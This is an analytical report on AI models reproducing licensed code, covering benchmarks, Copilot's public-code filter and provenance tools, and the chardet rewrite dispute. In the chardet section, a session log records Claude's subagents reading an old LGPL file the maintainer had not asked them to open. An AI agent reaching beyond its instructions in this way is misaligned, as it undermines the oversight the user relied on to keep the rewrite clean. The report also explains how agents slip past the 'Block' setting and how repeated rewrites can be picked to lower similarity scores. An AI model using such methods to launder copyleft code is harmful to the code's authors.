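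The reference models were imperfect controls because the target models had also trained on other code in the meantime, so some of their success may reflect better programming skills. A functional match is also limited evidence in a licence audit, because copyright protects how code is written, not what it does. Such a match is more worrying for a company whose private business rules ended up in the training data than for Mara, who published her method openly.

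### Models and agents in 2026

None of the models named in the licence tests above was released after 2024, and nobody appears to have published comparable rates for the leading models of 2026. There are newer results on code overlap, but they come from tests of programming ability.

*E2E-SWE* (2026) gives models 186 tasks, each to build a whole codebase modelled on a public GitHub repository. It measures the share of generated code made up of 12-token runs that also occur in the original repository. This overlap reached 98.38% for Claude Fable 5 and 98.49% for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 33.34% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 14.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are shares of code, not of tasks in which a model copied, but they give reason to doubt that newer models always copy less. High overlap did not guarantee a working program.

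Runs of 12 tokens can easily match by coincidence. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, uses a stricter minimum of 25 consecutive tokens. It also has a second model search the agents' work for non-obvious details from the original code. The paper describes both checks as imperfect, since an agent can use memorised code without repeating it exactly. Neither check considers licences.

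Tests of single functions now cover only part of how people use models. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had written almost all the code in a large proportion of the new projects it sampled. An agent working on a repository reads the existing files before it writes more. Colombo and colleagues found that matching context can raise the rate of copying about sixfold, but no published test shows whether this also happens when an agent builds a whole licensed project.

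### Why the rates differ

| Test | Attempts | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 50 draws from many prompts | A JPlag or Dolos score above 0.5 | 61% chance for GPT-4 |
| Colombo and colleagues | Best of 5 | A JPlag score above 0.7 | 3.35% of methods |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | All four conditions for striking similarity | 0% to 2.17% of functions |
| *Insights and Analysis of Open-source License Violation Risks in LLMs Generated Code* | Many fragments | A clone anywhere in the repositories searched | 60.9% to 68.5% of longer fragments |
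| Meeus and colleagues | 1 | Same behaviour, different text, no match from the reference | 0.3% to 3.4% of selected functions |

The choice of prompts can change a result even if the scoring stays the same. *Poster*, a short account of the CodeIPPrompt project by Yu, Wu and colleagues, uses a larger set of prompts than the main CodeIPPrompt paper. It gives CodeParrot-1.5B a 52% chance of a match in 50 draws, compared with 99% in the main paper. Copilot's figure is 64% in both.

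Results also depend on the size of the index, because a test that compares output with a single original will miss copies of any other code. SFSCON's *Does using AI code assistants involve OSS plagiarism risk?* (2025) announces a study that used SCANOSS to check model output against a broad index of open-source code, and suggests that similarity may be more common than earlier tests indicated. But unrelated code is also more likely to match something in a larger index.

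### Elicited copying and ordinary use

Most of these tests measure elicited reproduction, because the researchers wrote their prompts to encourage copying. A prompt with the exact name, inputs and description of a well-known function gives far more clues to its source than a programmer's request for "something to turn 1:30:00 into seconds". Researchers can use such tests to prove that a model can reproduce a function and to compare models fairly under the same conditions. Nobody knows how many real requests resemble the test prompts, so the results can't be used to determine how often users receive copied code.

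The following invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 2% of a company's requests closely resemble a widely copied function, and the model reproduces licensed code in 1% of those cases and in 0.01% of all others. The overall rate is then:

0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

A test that used only the first kind of request would give a rate of 1%, more than 30 times the rate in ordinary use. To measure the real rate, researchers would need to collect a random sample of actual requests, with the surrounding code, and check which suggestions the programmers kept.

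Even a low rate can matter in a large project. If an agent writes 2,000 functions and each has an independent 0.03% chance of reproducing licensed code, the finished repository has about a 45% chance of containing at least one copy.

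## Tools that look up the source of generated code

A programmer who accepts a suggestion from an AI assistant must work out from the suggestion alone whether it matches someone else's code. To find a match, GitHub Copilot searches public repositories, SourceTracker searches a model's training corpus, and CodeGenLink searches the web.

Suppose Priya works for a company that sells closed-source software. She asks an assistant for a function that converts clock times into seconds, and it produces Mara's 20 lines unchanged. Mara's GPL repository and Lin's MIT project are both public on GitHub, and Jonas's answer is still on Stack Overflow.

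### How Copilot checks for public code

In June 2022, GitHub introduced a filter that could block Copilot's suggestions if at least 150 characters, ignoring spaces, matched public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). A year later, GitHub (2023) began testing code referencing, which lists the repositories where the matching code appears and their licences. Users can now choose "Block", which hides suggestions that match or nearly match public code, or "Allow", which shows them with references.

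According to GitHub's documentation, the check compares a suggestion and its surrounding code (about 150 characters) with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. The index leaves out private repositories and everything outside GitHub, so it would not contain Jonas's answer. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can miss new code and list code that the owner has since deleted. The search has to finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds to avoid delaying the suggestion.

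The five-line core of Mara's function has 84 characters without spaces, so it is too short to match by itself. Her full 20 lines would have about 340 characters at the same average line length. The check includes surrounding code, so it could also find the function if Priya accepted it a few lines at a time.

With "Block" selected, Priya would never see Mara's function. With "Allow", she would see the references only after accepting the suggestion, in her editor's log. For each match, the log lists the address of the file and the name of the licence, if Copilot found one. Copilot does not check code that Priya wrote herself or suggestions she has altered. GitHub says that typically less than 1% of suggestions match public code.

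GitHub's published sample logs show how hard a reference can be to interpret. They use FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces certain numbers with words. One log lists two matches for the same suggestion, one under GPL version 3 and one with no licence found. Because the exercise is so common, the suggestion may not have come from either repository.

### Whether the check covers Copilot's agents

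Blocking works less well for agents, which write and change files with little supervision. In February 2026, GitHub extended code referencing to its coding agent, now called the cloud agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) states that this agent does not support the "Block" setting. Even if a company has selected it, the agent can use matching code, and the session log then shows a link to the original.

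GitHub's *Application card* for its agents states that Copilot CLI, which works from the command line, may also produce matching code under the "Block" setting. GitHub's documentation does not list Copilot CLI among the products that provide references. Spark, which builds whole applications from a description, may also produce matching code under "Block" and provides no references.

| Copilot product | Does "Block" stop matches? | Where references appear |
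|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in the editor | Yes | Editor log, after the user accepts |
| Cloud agent | No | Session log |
| CLI | Not always | Not among the listed products |
| Spark | Not always | Nowhere |

GitHub's pages are inconsistent about Copilot Chat. The documentation on code referencing describes how Chat shows references in JetBrains editors and Visual Studio, but the *Application card* for Chat lists these editors among the products where Chat blocks matching code instead. The card also advises users to scan generated code for intellectual-property problems whatever setting they choose.

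### Links from a rival assistant

An assistant can also give links without searching an index of code for exact matches. Bifolco and colleagues, who later built CodeGenLink, studied the links that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Copilot gave for the code they generated. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports that the team found a mix of relevant and irrelevant links, and that up to 48% of Gemini's were unrelated to the code. Bifolco's team suspected that the assistants had used search engines, but the links overlapped little with ordinary search results.

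A Copilot reference is stronger evidence than a Gemini link because the listed file contained similar code when GitHub last indexed it. Priya would first have to check whether the page Gemini linked to contains her function. Other assistants can also use GitHub's search, which GitHub made available through Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service for checking model output.

### How SourceTracker searches a training corpus

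SourceTracker searches a model's training data for the source of generated code. Comparing a function with every file in a large corpus would take too long, so SourceTracker first uses a quick, approximate search to select a few candidates and then compares those more closely.

The quick search uses an encoder, a neural network that converts a piece of code into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. If two pieces of code are alike, their vectors should point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical:

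cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The encoder has 300 million parameters. To train it, the researchers took complete code samples from The Stack v2 and cut a 60-token fragment from each. Working with 2,048 pairs at a time, they adjusted the encoder to move each fragment's vector closer to its own sample's vector and further from the other samples' vectors. They replaced some names in half the fragments so that the encoder would learn to recognise renamed code.

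For Priya's function, the full system would work as follows:

1. Convert the function into a vector.
2. Retrieve the 100 samples with the most similar vectors.
3. Compute fingerprints for the function and all 100 samples by winnowing, with *k* = 5 and *w* = 4.
4. Rank the samples by the Jaccard index, this time counting shared fingerprints instead of shared runs of tokens.

With these settings, any shared run of eight characters guarantees a shared fingerprint, whereas SCANOSS's recommended settings require a run of 93. Matching on such short runs would produce many false matches in a large index, but this matters less when there are only 100 candidates to rank.

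The vectors are in a database that links each one to some of its neighbours. A search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the most similar vectors, so it examines only a small part of the database and can miss the true source. The ranking step cannot recover a source that is not among the 100 candidates. Averaged over all the fragment lengths tested, the true source was missing from the candidates for about 21% of fragments, mostly short ones. Doubling the number of candidates to 200 reduced the share to about 18% but did not improve the final ranking.

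### How accurate and fast SourceTracker is

The researchers drew 10 million samples from The Stack v2 for training and testing, but in the accuracy tests they searched collections of at most 100,000. The full training version of The Stack v2 has about 583 million files, nearly 6,000 times as many. A larger collection contains more similar files that could outrank the right one, so accuracy on a real corpus could be lower.

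The measure of accuracy was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all fragments. A fragment scores 1 if its true source comes first in the results, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if the source is missing. If the source came first for one fragment and fourth for another, the mean would be (1 + 1/4) / 2, or 62.5%.

| Fragment length in tokens | Vectors only | Winnowing only | Both steps | OLMoTrace |
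|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| 15 | 21.9% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| 30 | 53.8% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 39.2% |
| 60 | 81.2% | 84.2% | 89.6% | 44.3% |
| 120 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 95.4% | 53.4% |
| 480 | 98.8% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 67.3% |

Winnowing alone did better on very short fragments, which give the encoder little information. The two-step search matched it at 30 tokens, about the size of the core of Mara's function, and was the most accurate from 60 tokens upwards. Her full 20 lines would have roughly 120 tokens.

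OLMoTrace, which searches for exact runs of training text, did best on seven-token fragments but fell far behind on longer ones. Replacing a name in the code splits a long match into short pieces that appear in many files. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the paper labels the OLMoTrace test as a test on renamed code, while the other results mix renamed and unmodified fragments.

The renaming in these tests was also mild. Only words that had more than three letters and occurred more than twice in the fragment could change, and each had a 20% chance of changing. In the core of Mara's function, only `total` meets both conditions, so the "renamed" version would be identical to the original four times out of five, whereas the type 2 version shown earlier changes every name. Raising the chance from 10% to 60% lowered the two-step search's average score from 72.6% to 68.6%, but the less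 frequent names still stayed the same.

The researchers did not test type 3 or type 4 clones. A model could have combined several sources to produce such code, so there might be no single correct source. They also tested fragments cut from real files instead of code generated by a model. The scores therefore measure how well the system finds a known source after light editing, but not how often it would find the source of an assistant's suggestion.

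The two-step search is much faster than winnowing on a very large corpus. Winnowing's search time grows almost in proportion to the number of samples. The researchers fitted a formula to their measurements that, if its unit is seconds, predicts winnowing would take about four seconds for a billion samples and nine minutes for 100 billion. They expect the vector search to take less than a second even for billions of samples, and ranking the 100 candidates adds 0.3 milliseconds. The times for billions of samples are extrapolated from smaller collections.

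The system suits only models whose makers published their training data, such as StarCoder2, because someone must first index the whole corpus.

### How CodeGenLink searches the web

CodeGenLink works without the training corpus. It is an extension for Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code, and it can either generate a function and look for its source or check code that the user selects. For Priya's function, it would do the following:

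1. Ask an OpenAI model with web search for pages related to the code.
2. Extract the code from each page, using separate rules for sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow.
3. Compare that code with Priya's function and discard pages below a similarity threshold.
4. Look for a licence and show the remaining links with any licence found.

Users can measure similarity either with a clone detector, which finds matching passages, or by comparing how often each token occurs in the two pieces of code.

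For a GitHub page, CodeGenLink uses the licence in GitHub's record of the repository or, if there is none, looks for a licence file. For some other sites, it applies one fixed licence to everything, and elsewhere it searches the page for the names of known licences. The fixed licence for Stack Overflow is CC BY-SA 4.0, which is the wrong version for posts from before May 2018.

*CodeGenLink* reports a test on Java and Python tasks from two collections. The 101 tasks from CodeSearchNet were easier than usual, because the researchers chose tasks for which they already knew of at least one relevant link. They picked the 100 tasks from CoderEval at random. Two of the researchers judged every link.

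| | CodeSearchNet | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 100 |
| Links found | 278 | 263 |
| Highly relevant links | 29 (10%) | 14 (5%) |
| Tasks with a highly relevant link | 26 | 11 |
| Links with a licence found | 109 | 131 |
| Licences judged correct | 103 | 120 |

Most links were therefore of little use before filtering. On the CodeSearchNet tasks, 88% of the links that passed the clone detector at a threshold of 0.5 were relevant, rising to 100% at 0.8. For the token measure, the figures were 58% and 81%. A stricter threshold removes more bad links but leaves more tasks with no link.

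The researchers could not measure how many true sources the tool missed, since nobody knows the full set of sources for generated code.

The tool found a licence for only 44% of the links, mainly because many of the others led to blogs and tutorials that did not clearly state one. About 93% of the licences it found were correct. This figure measures whether the tool correctly identified the licence on the linked page, not whether the page's owner had the right to grant it, so a link to Lin's project labelled MIT would count as correct.

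### What a match means in each tool

| | Copilot | SourceTracker | CodeGenLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it searches | Public GitHub repositories | A published training corpus | The web |
| What a match shows | Similar code was on GitHub at the last refresh | Similar code was in the corpus | Similar code is on a web page now |
| Could it find Jonas's answer? | No | Only if the indexed corpus includes it | Yes |
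| Does it work if the corpus is secret? | Yes | No | Yes |

A match in Copilot or CodeGenLink does not show that the model learned from the matching code. Someone may have published that code after training ended, or another user may have put the same model's output on GitHub. Priya could find her function in that user's repository and conclude that the user wrote it, when the model had generated both copies from Mara's code. The CodeGenLink paper acknowledges that the tool cannot tell which of two matching pieces an AI model wrote, and lists this as future work.

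SourceTracker avoids this problem because it searches only the model's training data. However, as with OLMoTrace, a match does not prove that the model learned the function from that particular file.

### Why the nearest match may be a later copy

All three tools search for similar code, and none uses dates to determine which copy came first. The code most similar to Priya's function may therefore be a copy of Mara's work that carries a different licence.

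SourceTracker can rank a copy above the original even when the function is identical in both files. Suppose Priya's function has 60 fingerprints, all of which appear in both Lin's file and Mara's. Lin's file has 80 fingerprints in total, and Mara's has 600. The Jaccard index is 60 / 80 = 0.75 for Lin's file and 60 / 600 = 0.10 for Mara's, so Lin's ranks first because it contains less other code.

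Small edits can have the same effect. If Lin had corrected a spelling mistake in an error message and the model reproduced the correction, her version would be the closer match. This would be good evidence that the model had learned from Lin's copy, but it would not make Lin the author or cancel Mara's licence.

Mara's version may not be in the searched collection. The licence filter in The Stack v2 would exclude it, so even a perfect search of that corpus would lead to Lin. Copilot's index would not include it if Mara had published it on her own website or deleted her repository before GitHub last refreshed the index.

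When the true source was not the top result, the SourceTracker paper used a language model to rate how similar the retrieved code was, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for clearly derived. Average ratings for these wrong results rose from 1.4 for the shortest fragments to 2.6 for the longest, compared with 3.5 to 4.9 for true sources. The paper regards similar code as useful to a programmer even when it is not the source, but in a licence audit it could lead Priya to credit the wrong person.

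Copilot lists several matches, so Priya might see both Mara's GPL repository and Lin's MIT project. In 2022, GitHub planned to let users sort matches by commit date, but the log entries it now describes don't include a date for the matching code. The entries link to an exact version of each file, so Priya could open the file's history to see when the function first appeared there, then search a wider archive for an earlier commit.

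### Who has to act on a match

GitHub's terms of service, which took effect on 27 April 2026, make users responsible for deciding whether the code they receive needs a third party's licence and, if so, for complying with it.

GitHub gives Copilot Business and Enterprise customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims against them. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes this conditional on customers either selecting "Block" or complying with the licences in the references. If Copilot cited only Lin's project, Priya's company could meet this condition by following the MIT licence, but it would still lack Mara's permission. The indemnity might pay for a dispute, but it would not give the company a right to keep distributing her code.

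Someone also has to read the cloud agent's session logs, because "Block" does not stop the agent from producing matching code. Each of the agent's commit messages links to the session log, so a reviewer can find the references months later. References for suggestions in a JetBrains editor are in a log file on the programmer's computer, where a compliance team may never see them.

Once Priya has traced the function as far back as she can, she has three main options:

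- **Attribute it.** This is enough only if the original has a permissive licence. A Copilot reference gives only the licence's name and the file's address, so Priya would have to copy the full licence text and copyright notice from the repository.
- **Replace it.** For GPL code in a closed product, this is often the simplest solution. Priya could ask a colleague who has not seen Mara's code to write a new function from a description of the task, or use a library with a suitable licence and declare it in the manifest. Renaming the variables would not be enough. It would produce a type 2 clone, and because Copilot does not check altered suggestions, the licence problem would remain without a warning.
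- **Relicense.** The company could release its whole program under the GPL, which few sellers of closed software would accept. It could also ask Mara for a separate licence, free or paid. Only the copyright owner can grant one, so an agreement with Lin would be worthless for this function.

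## The chardet rewrite and what a low similarity score shows

A company that cannot accept the licence on copied code can rewrite the code, and a maintainer can do the same with a whole library. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, used an AI model to write a new version and dropped the library's copyleft licence. He defended the change by citing a similarity score of about 1%, and lawyers and researchers have since argued over what such a score can prove.

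### The dispute

Chardet guesses a file's character encoding so that programs can display the text correctly. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 as a Python translation of a C++ library from Mozilla. He released it under the LGPL, which requires changed versions of a library to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard took over as maintainer in 2012. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and in 2021 Blanchard wrote that he would change the licence if he could (Corbet, *The relicensing of chardet*, 2026).

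On 2 March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Anthropic's model Claude, under the MIT licence. It kept the package's name and its public interface, the functions that other programs call. Two days later, Pilgrim objected on GitHub. Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project, given their "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard admitted the exposure but replied that JPlag had measured at most 1.29% similarity between the new code and the previous release.

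On 24 March, Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which, unlike MIT, does not require a notice. He explains that this avoids the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-generated code. The change does not answer Pilgrim's objection. If the new version is a derived work, meaning one based on protected parts of the old code, Blanchard could not put those parts under either licence. chardet's *Changelog* now lists 7.0.0 as 0BSD-licensed, so an auditor could find the MIT licence in an early copy of that version and 0BSD in the project's records.

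Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL. In a comment that Willison quoted on 27 March, he pointed out that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this copyright analysis is probably right. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, treats the case as a prime example of copyleft laundering. He argues that copyleft always depended on rewriting code taking more work than complying with its licence, and Blanchard's rewrite took five days.

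According to Hatta, nobody had taken the dispute to court by June 2026. Version 7.6.0 came out on 14 August, still under the new licence.

### What the scores measured

In a later post, Blanchard published JPlag results for many pairs of versions. His figure for the rewrite there is 1.30%.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
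| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The second row shows why the average can be misleading. JPlag's maximum is the share of the shorter program that matches the longer one, while its average divides the matching tokens in both programs by all the tokens in both. Suppose an old version has 10,000 tokens and a new one has 475,000, including 8,000 kept from the old version. The maximum is 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%, but the average is only 16,000 / 485,000 = 3.3%, even though most of the old program is still there.

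Version 6.0.0 also had a low average similarity, at 3.30%. Blanchard attributes this to training infrastructure he had added, and by his count the generated language tables grew from about 32,600 lines to 282,800. The detection code carried over unchanged, and he accepts that 6.0.0 was still a derived work under the LGPL, but an auditor who saw only the average could have concluded that it wasn't.

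The maximum of 1.30% is therefore the more useful figure for 7.0.0. It comes from three matches totalling 47 tokens, which implies that JPlag counted about 3,600 tokens in the new version. One match consists of import statements, another sets up a command-line program, and the third pairs a list of language codes with unrelated settings. The matches are better evidence than the percentage, because a copied 40-token function would have raised the score by only about one percentage point.

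Blanchard also ran `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line of a file. It attributed to Pilgrim all 7,188 lines of version 1.0, 1,207 lines of 6.0.0 and none of the 3,931 lines of 7.0.0, even with git's most thorough search for copied lines. This rules out long verbatim copies but little else, since git attributes a reworded line to whoever reworded it. The command attributes all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, although he says he did not write the code by hand.

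A third tool, Copydetect, uses winnowing to compare individual files. Its highest score was 59%, for a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package. A 10% match between the old and new main detector files is more interesting, because both files count null bytes in the same way to recognise certain encodings and both have a table that replaces some encoding names with others. Blanchard considers these overlaps unavoidable in any program that detects encodings.

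His comparison of the two designs is more informative than any of the scores. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each of which read the text byte by byte and updated its own confidence. The new one passes the text through 12 stages that either identify the encoding or rule some out. JPlag cannot compare designs in this way. This matters because, as Corbet explains, if a model had translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be low, but most people would still call the result a derived work. Chardet itself began as a translation from C++.

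### What the model had seen

Blanchard first said he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree, and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. Willison noticed that the published plan referred to one of the old files. Blanchard then searched his session transcripts and published a log of the old source files Claude had read.

| Date | Old files Claude read | Reason |
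|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard wanted the same grouping of encodings by era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard suggested them for preparing training data |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` from 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Claude needed the function signatures for a speed comparison |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` from 6.0.0 | Claude's subagents looked up how some old options behaved |

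The last entry is the most serious. Subagents, which are helper processes that a coding agent starts for part of a task, fetched all 567 lines of the old main detector file, although Blanchard had not asked them to. The file contains design patterns that go back to Mozilla. Claude had finished the new detection engine by then, and the session concerned only compatibility with older versions.

The subagents extracted a table of replacement encoding names from that file, so the similar table that Copydetect found may not be a coincidence. But according to the changelog, Blanchard added the option to replace old names in 2022. By `git blame`, he wrote 510 of the file's 567 lines and Pilgrim wrote 32. Blanchard argues that he can license his own code as he likes, which is more convincing for a table he compiled himself than for code built around the older design.

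Claude never opened the old files that do the detecting, but when Blanchard asked it to describe chardet without looking anything up, it explained the overall design and how individual components work. It also left out several components, got a formula wrong and made up names for values that are unnamed in the code. Blanchard takes the description as proof that chardet was in the training data, while Willison thinks this is very likely but impossible to confirm. The errors suggest that Claude could not recite the source reliably, but they don't rule out functional memorisation, where a model writes different code that does the same thing as the original.

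### Clean-room work

Clean-room work is the traditional way to rewrite a program without copying it. One team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, then writes new code from the description alone. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the BIOS, the built-in start-up software of IBM's personal computer.

A clean room is a way to produce evidence, because a team that never saw the original cannot have copied from it. The law does not require one. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such evidence helped the chip maker NEC in a case against Intel. The court used a clean-room version to conclude that the remaining similarities between the companies' low-level processor code came from functional constraints.

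Blanchard describes his process as an approximation. He wrote the specification and Claude wrote the code, but both had already been exposed to the original. Mandel and colleagues point out that this problem affects any AI clean room, because the model itself could be the source of copied expression if its training data includes the program. Meeker adds that developers cannot be completely shielded from an open-source original, because anyone can read it.

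### Computer Associates v. Altai

In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992), a US appeal court considered a program that had been rewritten after proven copying. Arney, a programmer, secretly took source code with him when he left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai. He used it to write OSCAR, a component that let Altai's scheduling software run on different operating systems. About 30% of OSCAR 3.4 came from Computer Associates' code, and Altai had to pay $364,444.

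When Altai learned of the copying, it assigned eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR to rewrite the affected parts. The company kept Arney away from the project, locked up his copy of the code and gave the programmers a description of the operating-system services they needed. The rewrite took about six months. Computer Associates argued that the result, OSCAR 3.5, still copied its program's structure, including the way the modules exchanged information and the list of services they requested.

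The court agreed that copyright can protect a program's structure as well as its text. It set out three steps for comparing structures:

1. **Abstraction.** Describe the original at several levels, from single instructions through modules to the program's overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, remove ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictate, and anything in the public domain.
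3. **Comparison.** Compare whatever remains with the new program.

Filtration comes first because copyright does not cover ideas. Walker relies on an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book explaining a bookkeeping system. The author's copyright did not cover the book's ruled forms, because nobody could use the system without similar forms. Protecting them would have given him control over the system itself. Similarly, if a program can do its job in only one practical way, protecting that way would give the first programmer a monopoly on the job.

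This step would probably exclude the parts of Mara's function that split the text at the colons and multiply by 60. It might keep her choice of error messages and the order of her checks. The computer scientist Philip Greenspun gives the example of a library call that is the only way to display text on an Android phone.

JPlag does no such filtering. Filtering would probably remove all three of its matches in chardet, but its score also doesn't measure structure, which the court compares. Blanchard therefore applies the Altai test to the design. He argues that the old structure is gone and that other encoding detectors use the same general techniques as his new one, such as checking first for a marker at the start of the file. One of his examples, IBM's detector, drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet, so it is weaker evidence that programmers arrive at these techniques independently.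 No court has examined his analysis.

He did copy the public interface so that existing programs would keep working. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court found that Google's copying of 11,500 lines of interface code was fair use. Mandel and colleagues note that the Court did not decide whether copyright protects interfaces.

### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) tests how low the similarity score can be when the model rewriting the code has full access to the original. The study used six copyleft Python projects of up to 15,000 lines, including a face-swapping tool and a program that sets up private networks. For each run, an operator gave an AI agent a copy of the project and a prompt to rewrite it. A second prompt had the agent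 repair the new version until it passed a set of tests. No person edited the code.

The first 15 rewrites covered one project, with five models and three prompts. The median similarity was 64% with the prompt to keep the file layout, 51% with the prompt to use a different programming style and 22% with the prompt to create a completely new design. The initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. For the other 54 rewrites, the researchers ran the new-design prompt three times with each of three models on each of the six projects. The scores below are JPlag averages.

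| Project | Lowest | Median | Highest | Below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFMathTranslate | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 |
| Deep-Live-Cam | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 |
| ChatTTS | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 |
| Algo | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 |
| Heretic | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 |

Forty-two of the 54 scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the tests. The tests were fairly easy, with only five or six cases that ran between 20% and 58% of each original's code.

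The same model with the same prompt could produce very different scores. Three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on Algo gave 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between identical runs explained 61% of the variance in the scores, compared with 14% for the choice of project and 0.1% for the choice of model. The remaining 25% came from combinations of project and model. Some of the variation arose because agents left original files in place, as in the Heretic rewrite that scored 80.4%. With Heretic excluded, differences between identical runs still explained 52% of the variance.

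A developer could exploit this variation by making several rewrites and publishing the one with the lowest similarity score. For each of the 18 combinations of project and model, at least one run in three scored below 25%. Moumoula and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many rewrites a developer made and how they chose which one to publish.

They also measured how JPlag scores unrelated code. Pairs of rewrites from different projects had a median similarity of 3.0% and a maximum of 10.5%. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored 10.5% or less against their own originals, so JPlag could not distinguish them from unrelated programs. Chardet's score is lower than any of the 54, but this hardly strengthens Blanchard's case, since it is also lower than the typical score for two unrelated programs. The study may not apply directly to chardet, because most of its projects rely heavily on outside machine-learning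 libraries, while chardet's value lies in its own algorithms.

### Looking for other traces of the original

Other details might reveal a rewrite that JPlag cannot recognise. Moumoula and colleagues checked which outside libraries each rewrite imported. They also compiled a "fingerprint", which here means a list of telltale details, such as unusual strings, numbers and settings, rather than a set of hashes.

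The two clues distinguished the rewrites from unrelated projects, but not from new programs written for the same tasks. The rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports and 48% of the details on the list, while unrelated projects contained only 10% and 13%. But a face-swapping program will probably import the same image libraries whoever writes it, so one of the researchers wrote a new program for each of the six tasks without copying the original. These programs also contained 54% of the original's imports. On a slightly different list of details, they averaged 49.7% and the rewrites 44.5%.

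The researchers then tested whether either clue could separate the rewrites from the independent versions. Neither did better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.45 for imports and 0.40 for the telltale details. With only six independent versions, the margins of error are wide, and the researchers conclude only that they found no difference.

These six versions are also the weakest part of the study. Their author had read the originals and wrote the specifications from that knowledge, so the versions were not independent by the strict clean-room standard. The same researcher extended them after seeing the first results, which for one project reversed which group had more of the details. Still, the comparison shows that an auditor can easily mistake features the task requires for signs of copying, because those features are rare in unrelated software. The Altai court filtered out such features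 before comparing programs for the same reason.

### Two conclusions that do not follow

Pilgrim and Blanchard disagree partly because Pilgrim asks how the new code was made and whether its makers knew the old code, while Blanchard calls his version independent because of what it contains.

A low similarity score cannot settle Pilgrim's question. The agents in the study always had the original code, yet JPlag scored many of their rewrites like unrelated code. Session records are better evidence of how someone wrote a program. In chardet's case, they show that the model read some of the old source, although the similarity score gave no sign of it.

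But reading the original does not prove infringement. In Altai, the courts assumed that the company had access to the old code while writing OSCAR 3.5, and still found no infringement. Under the rule in Walker, an owner without direct evidence of copying must show both access and substantial similarity to the protected parts of the work. For public code, access is usually easy to show, so the dispute is about similarity. A developer who has read a GPL program may write another one for the same purpose, as long as the new program does not take protected expression from the old one.

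On the public evidence, Fontana's argument is stronger than Pilgrim's because the new version has a different design and nobody has identified protected material in it. The 1.30% similarity score adds little. Pilgrim could still change this assessment by identifying a specific part of the old structure that remains in the new version and that the task did not require.

### A clean room with two models

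Blanchard's model had been exposed to the program it was replacing. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) had already proposed dividing the work between two models. A strong model whose training data is secret writes instructions as comments in the code, and a weaker model trained on more carefully licensed data follows them. The weaker model receives the task, the starting code and the comments, but none of the strong model's other output.

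Hanmongkolchai tested this on 105 Python editing problems, with 20 attempts at each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the instructions. The code came from Comma (trained on the Common Pile), StarCoder2 Instruct or Microsoft's Phi-4 (whose training data is not public). The table gives the share of attempts that passed all the tests when the task description was detailed.

| Model writing the code | Alone | With Gemini's instructions |
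|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9.14% | 21.24% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct | 35.10% | 42.05% |
| Phi-4 | 54.71% | 68.67% |

The instructions more than doubled Comma's success rate, but the rate stayed far below Gemini's 57.66%. The experiment measured only whether the code worked. None of the tasks was to replace an existing copyleft program, and Hanmongkolchai does not claim that the output would be legally distinct from the code Gemini was trained on.

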